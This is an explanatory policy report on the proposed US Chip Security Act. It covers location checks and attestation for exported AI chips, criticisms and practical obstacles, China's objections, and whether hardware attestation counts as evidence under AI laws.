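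Nvidia was more confident in private, according to Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and cosponsor of the bill. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that he said the company's representatives responded to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster has a reason to present the bill as practical, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

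Both statements could be true. Making a GPU sign a timed reply takes modest engineering, and Nvidia already does something similar with Fleet Intelligence. Promising that the check will work for every exported chip on every customer's network is much harder. But the committee version that the association opposed did not require pings from every chip. It also allowed inspections, and companies have long counted their equipment. The objection that tracking is untested is weaker now that Nvidia has decided to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for cloud companies abroad.

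Huang took no position on the bill in his testimony. He wrote that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and offered to share information with the government. Both the statement and the offer are compatible with a mandate, but also with a voluntary arrangement in which Nvidia decides what to share.

Other critics think the bill asks for too little. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Rehman, a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, objects that the March version called for "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random. The June amendment uses the same word. If a smuggler keeps chips out of a data centre for nine months of the year, a surprise visit on a random day has a 75% chance of finding them missing, but one who knows the date well in advance can bring them back in time. Commerce could fix this in its regulations, because "periodic" does not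 rule out surprise visits. Inspectors would still need the host country to let them in at short notice.

Rehman also considers the deadlines far too long for a technology that moves as fast as AI, and wants Commerce to act well before they expire. The criticism is fair for the later stages, where an improved mechanism might not become compulsory until the end of 2030. In the first year, though, Commerce would have only 60 days between its report to Congress and its proposed regulations, and about three months after that to read the comments and write a final rule. A much shorter deadline would probably produce a rule that relied on whatever companies were already doing.

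### China's suspicions and competing chips

China reacted to the bill long before Congress was ready to vote on it. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors. Over the following weeks, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20, though they may have done so as much to help Chinese chip makers as to address any security concern.

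Beijing has also objected to the legislation itself. When lawmakers moved to add the three chip bills to the defence bill in July 2026, it denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

The June amendment gives Chinese buyers some reason for concern. It applies to any covered chip sold abroad, apparently including the H200s that the US government lets Nvidia sell to China case by case. A timed reply need not reveal anything about the owner's data, but the firmware that signs it comes from an American company subject to American law, and a Chinese customer cannot fully inspect the firmware or the chip. Buyers also have to consider what a later Congress might add to the requirements.

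Other countries have similar worries and may have more choice. A Gulf state or a Southeast Asian cloud company that dislikes being monitored by Washington could buy from Huawei or another maker outside American control. If enough buyers did, the United States would lose both sales and the information the checks were meant to provide. Huang argues more broadly that the United States is best served when the world's AI runs on American technology.

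The June amendment would require Commerce to assess every year how well foreign chips compete with American ones, and would let it waive the requirements if they put an undue burden on American companies. The conditions for a waiver are strict. Commerce would also have to find that the checks were inconsistent with national security and that its existing powers could not deal with the foreign chips on the market. It would then have to give Congress 30 days' notice with a detailed quantitative analysis.

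The July 2025 draft would instead have Commerce first extend American export rules to foreign-made chips through a Foreign Direct Product Rule, which covers goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. Commerce could waive the requirements only if this extension failed. The rule might work on a chip made at TSMC, but it would be hard to enforce against one that a Chinese factory made for a Chinese company.

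For now, buyers who want the fastest chips have few good alternatives to American suppliers, which limits how many would leave over a location check. The risk of losing buyers grows as competing chips improve. It is also greater if the law requires a mechanism that could switch chips off, because buyers would then risk losing the use of their data centres as well as their privacy.

### What a mandate would face in practice

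#### Chips already sold

The June requirement applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. A server that reached Malaysia in 2025 and stays with the same owner would therefore be outside the rule, though selling the server might bring it under the rule. Commerce could still ask where the server was and add it to the register. Nvidia could release a firmware update that let many older GPUs answer pings, but the amendment does not oblige owners to install one, and smugglers would have a strong incentive not to.

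#### Data centres that stay offline

Some owners keep their computers off the internet for security, so their chips cannot respond to a landmark outside the building. These sites could rely on inspections instead, or on a statement from the company that runs the site if that company is trusted. A landmark inside the building would not help much, because whoever controlled the building could move the landmark along with the chips. The rules would also have to cover spare chips and chips in transit, which are switched off for legitimate reasons.

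#### Design cycles

Chip makers finalize a design years before customers receive it, so a one-year deadline is realistic only for software, firmware and inspections. The exclusion of physical changes reflects this, but it also means the first mandatory system would have the weaknesses of current chips, including keys that a well-equipped laboratory might extract. If Commerce wanted stronger hardware later, it would have to persuade chip makers to add it or rely on other powers, and older chips would stay in use for years.

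#### Several vendors

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon protect and report their chips' identities in different ways. The amendment puts the duty on companies that design chips, not on factories such as TSMC that only make them. A data centre with GPUs from two designers might therefore end up with two monitoring programs, two sets of landmarks and two definitions of a failed check. Google and Amazon could avoid much of this by certifying the accelerators in their own buildings. A smaller designer would have to build a landmark network or pay to use someone else's, so a shared network and a common data format, like the one in Richardson's draft, would help new entrants most. A mandate could also raise the patent-licensing problems described earlier.

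#### Privacy

A ping reveals roughly where a chip is and when it is switched on. Enough pings would show how much computing power a company or country has and when that capacity grows. The June amendment directs Commerce to explain how the rules would apply in countries with privacy laws or laws that keep data within their borders, and allows "novel or flexible approaches" there. Location proofs that hide a chip's exact position, as in V-GAP, might qualify.

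The register is a harder issue because it would give the US government a list of who uses advanced AI chips worldwide. American export law restricts the public release of such information, but an allied government may worry more about American officials having the list than about its publication.

#### Staff at the Commerce Department

BIS would have to write the rule, keep the register, investigate failed checks and study improvements every year. The June amendment provides no money or staff for any of this, and in July 2026 IAPS found the bureau struggling with its existing work.

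The number of false alarms would depend heavily on how the rule defines a failure. If the system checked a million chips once a day and 0.1% failed for innocent reasons, such as repairs or network faults, it would produce 1,000 alarms a day. If owners had a week to fix the problem and resolved 99% of cases, about 10 a day would remain, or 3,650 a year. Grouping the alarms by data centre would reduce the number further, because one broken router can disconnect thousands of chips, but someone would still have to visit the suspicious sites.

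### Does attestation count as evidence under AI laws?

The Chip Security Act would give one kind of hardware attestation a formal role, since a chip's signed reply to a ping could help an exporter show that it had complied. The main laws that regulate AI models, the EU's AI Act and the leading American state laws, do not require hardware attestation or treat a valid attestation quote as proof of compliance.

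The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how much computation they used in training. Developers whose models pose a systemic risk must also evaluate them, report serious incidents, and protect both the models and the hardware they run on. A developer could offer an attested record as supporting evidence for any of these requirements, such as a record showing that the model's weights stayed inside a TEE. The EU's regulators could decide how much to rely on it. So although the authority plane has a "technical blueprint" for complying with the Act, the Act doesn't require such a system.

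Technical standards could strengthen attestation's legal position. Under the AI Act, a company that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. If such a standard called for attested test results, a developer that produced them would be presumed to comply on that point, and a regulator would need a reason to disagree.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act take a similar approach to the EU's, with less technical detail. They require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Under SB 53, developers must describe in their frameworks how they protect unreleased weights, and must not make materially false statements about their compliance with them. Attestation could help a developer defend a statement about its compliance, or help an investigator disprove one, but a developer can comply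 without it.

American federal courts already accept records from an electronic process if a qualified person certifies that the process produces accurate results, and lawyers routinely use hashes to show that a copy of a file matches the original. A court could admit a quote as evidence in the same way, with an engineer explaining how the chip made it. In the EU, a "qualified electronic seal" from an organisation carries a legal presumption that the data is intact and came from that organisation. An ordinary GPU signature would not get this presumption, because the seal has to rest on a certificate from a government-approved provider.

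Even if a court admitted an attestation quote as evidence, the other side could still argue that someone had extracted the key, that the reference value was wrong, or that the measured software left something out. A developer that wanted to rely on quotes in a dispute would need to keep the signatures, the certificates and revocation records from the time of each quote, and the source code behind each measurement. It would also need someone able to explain them.
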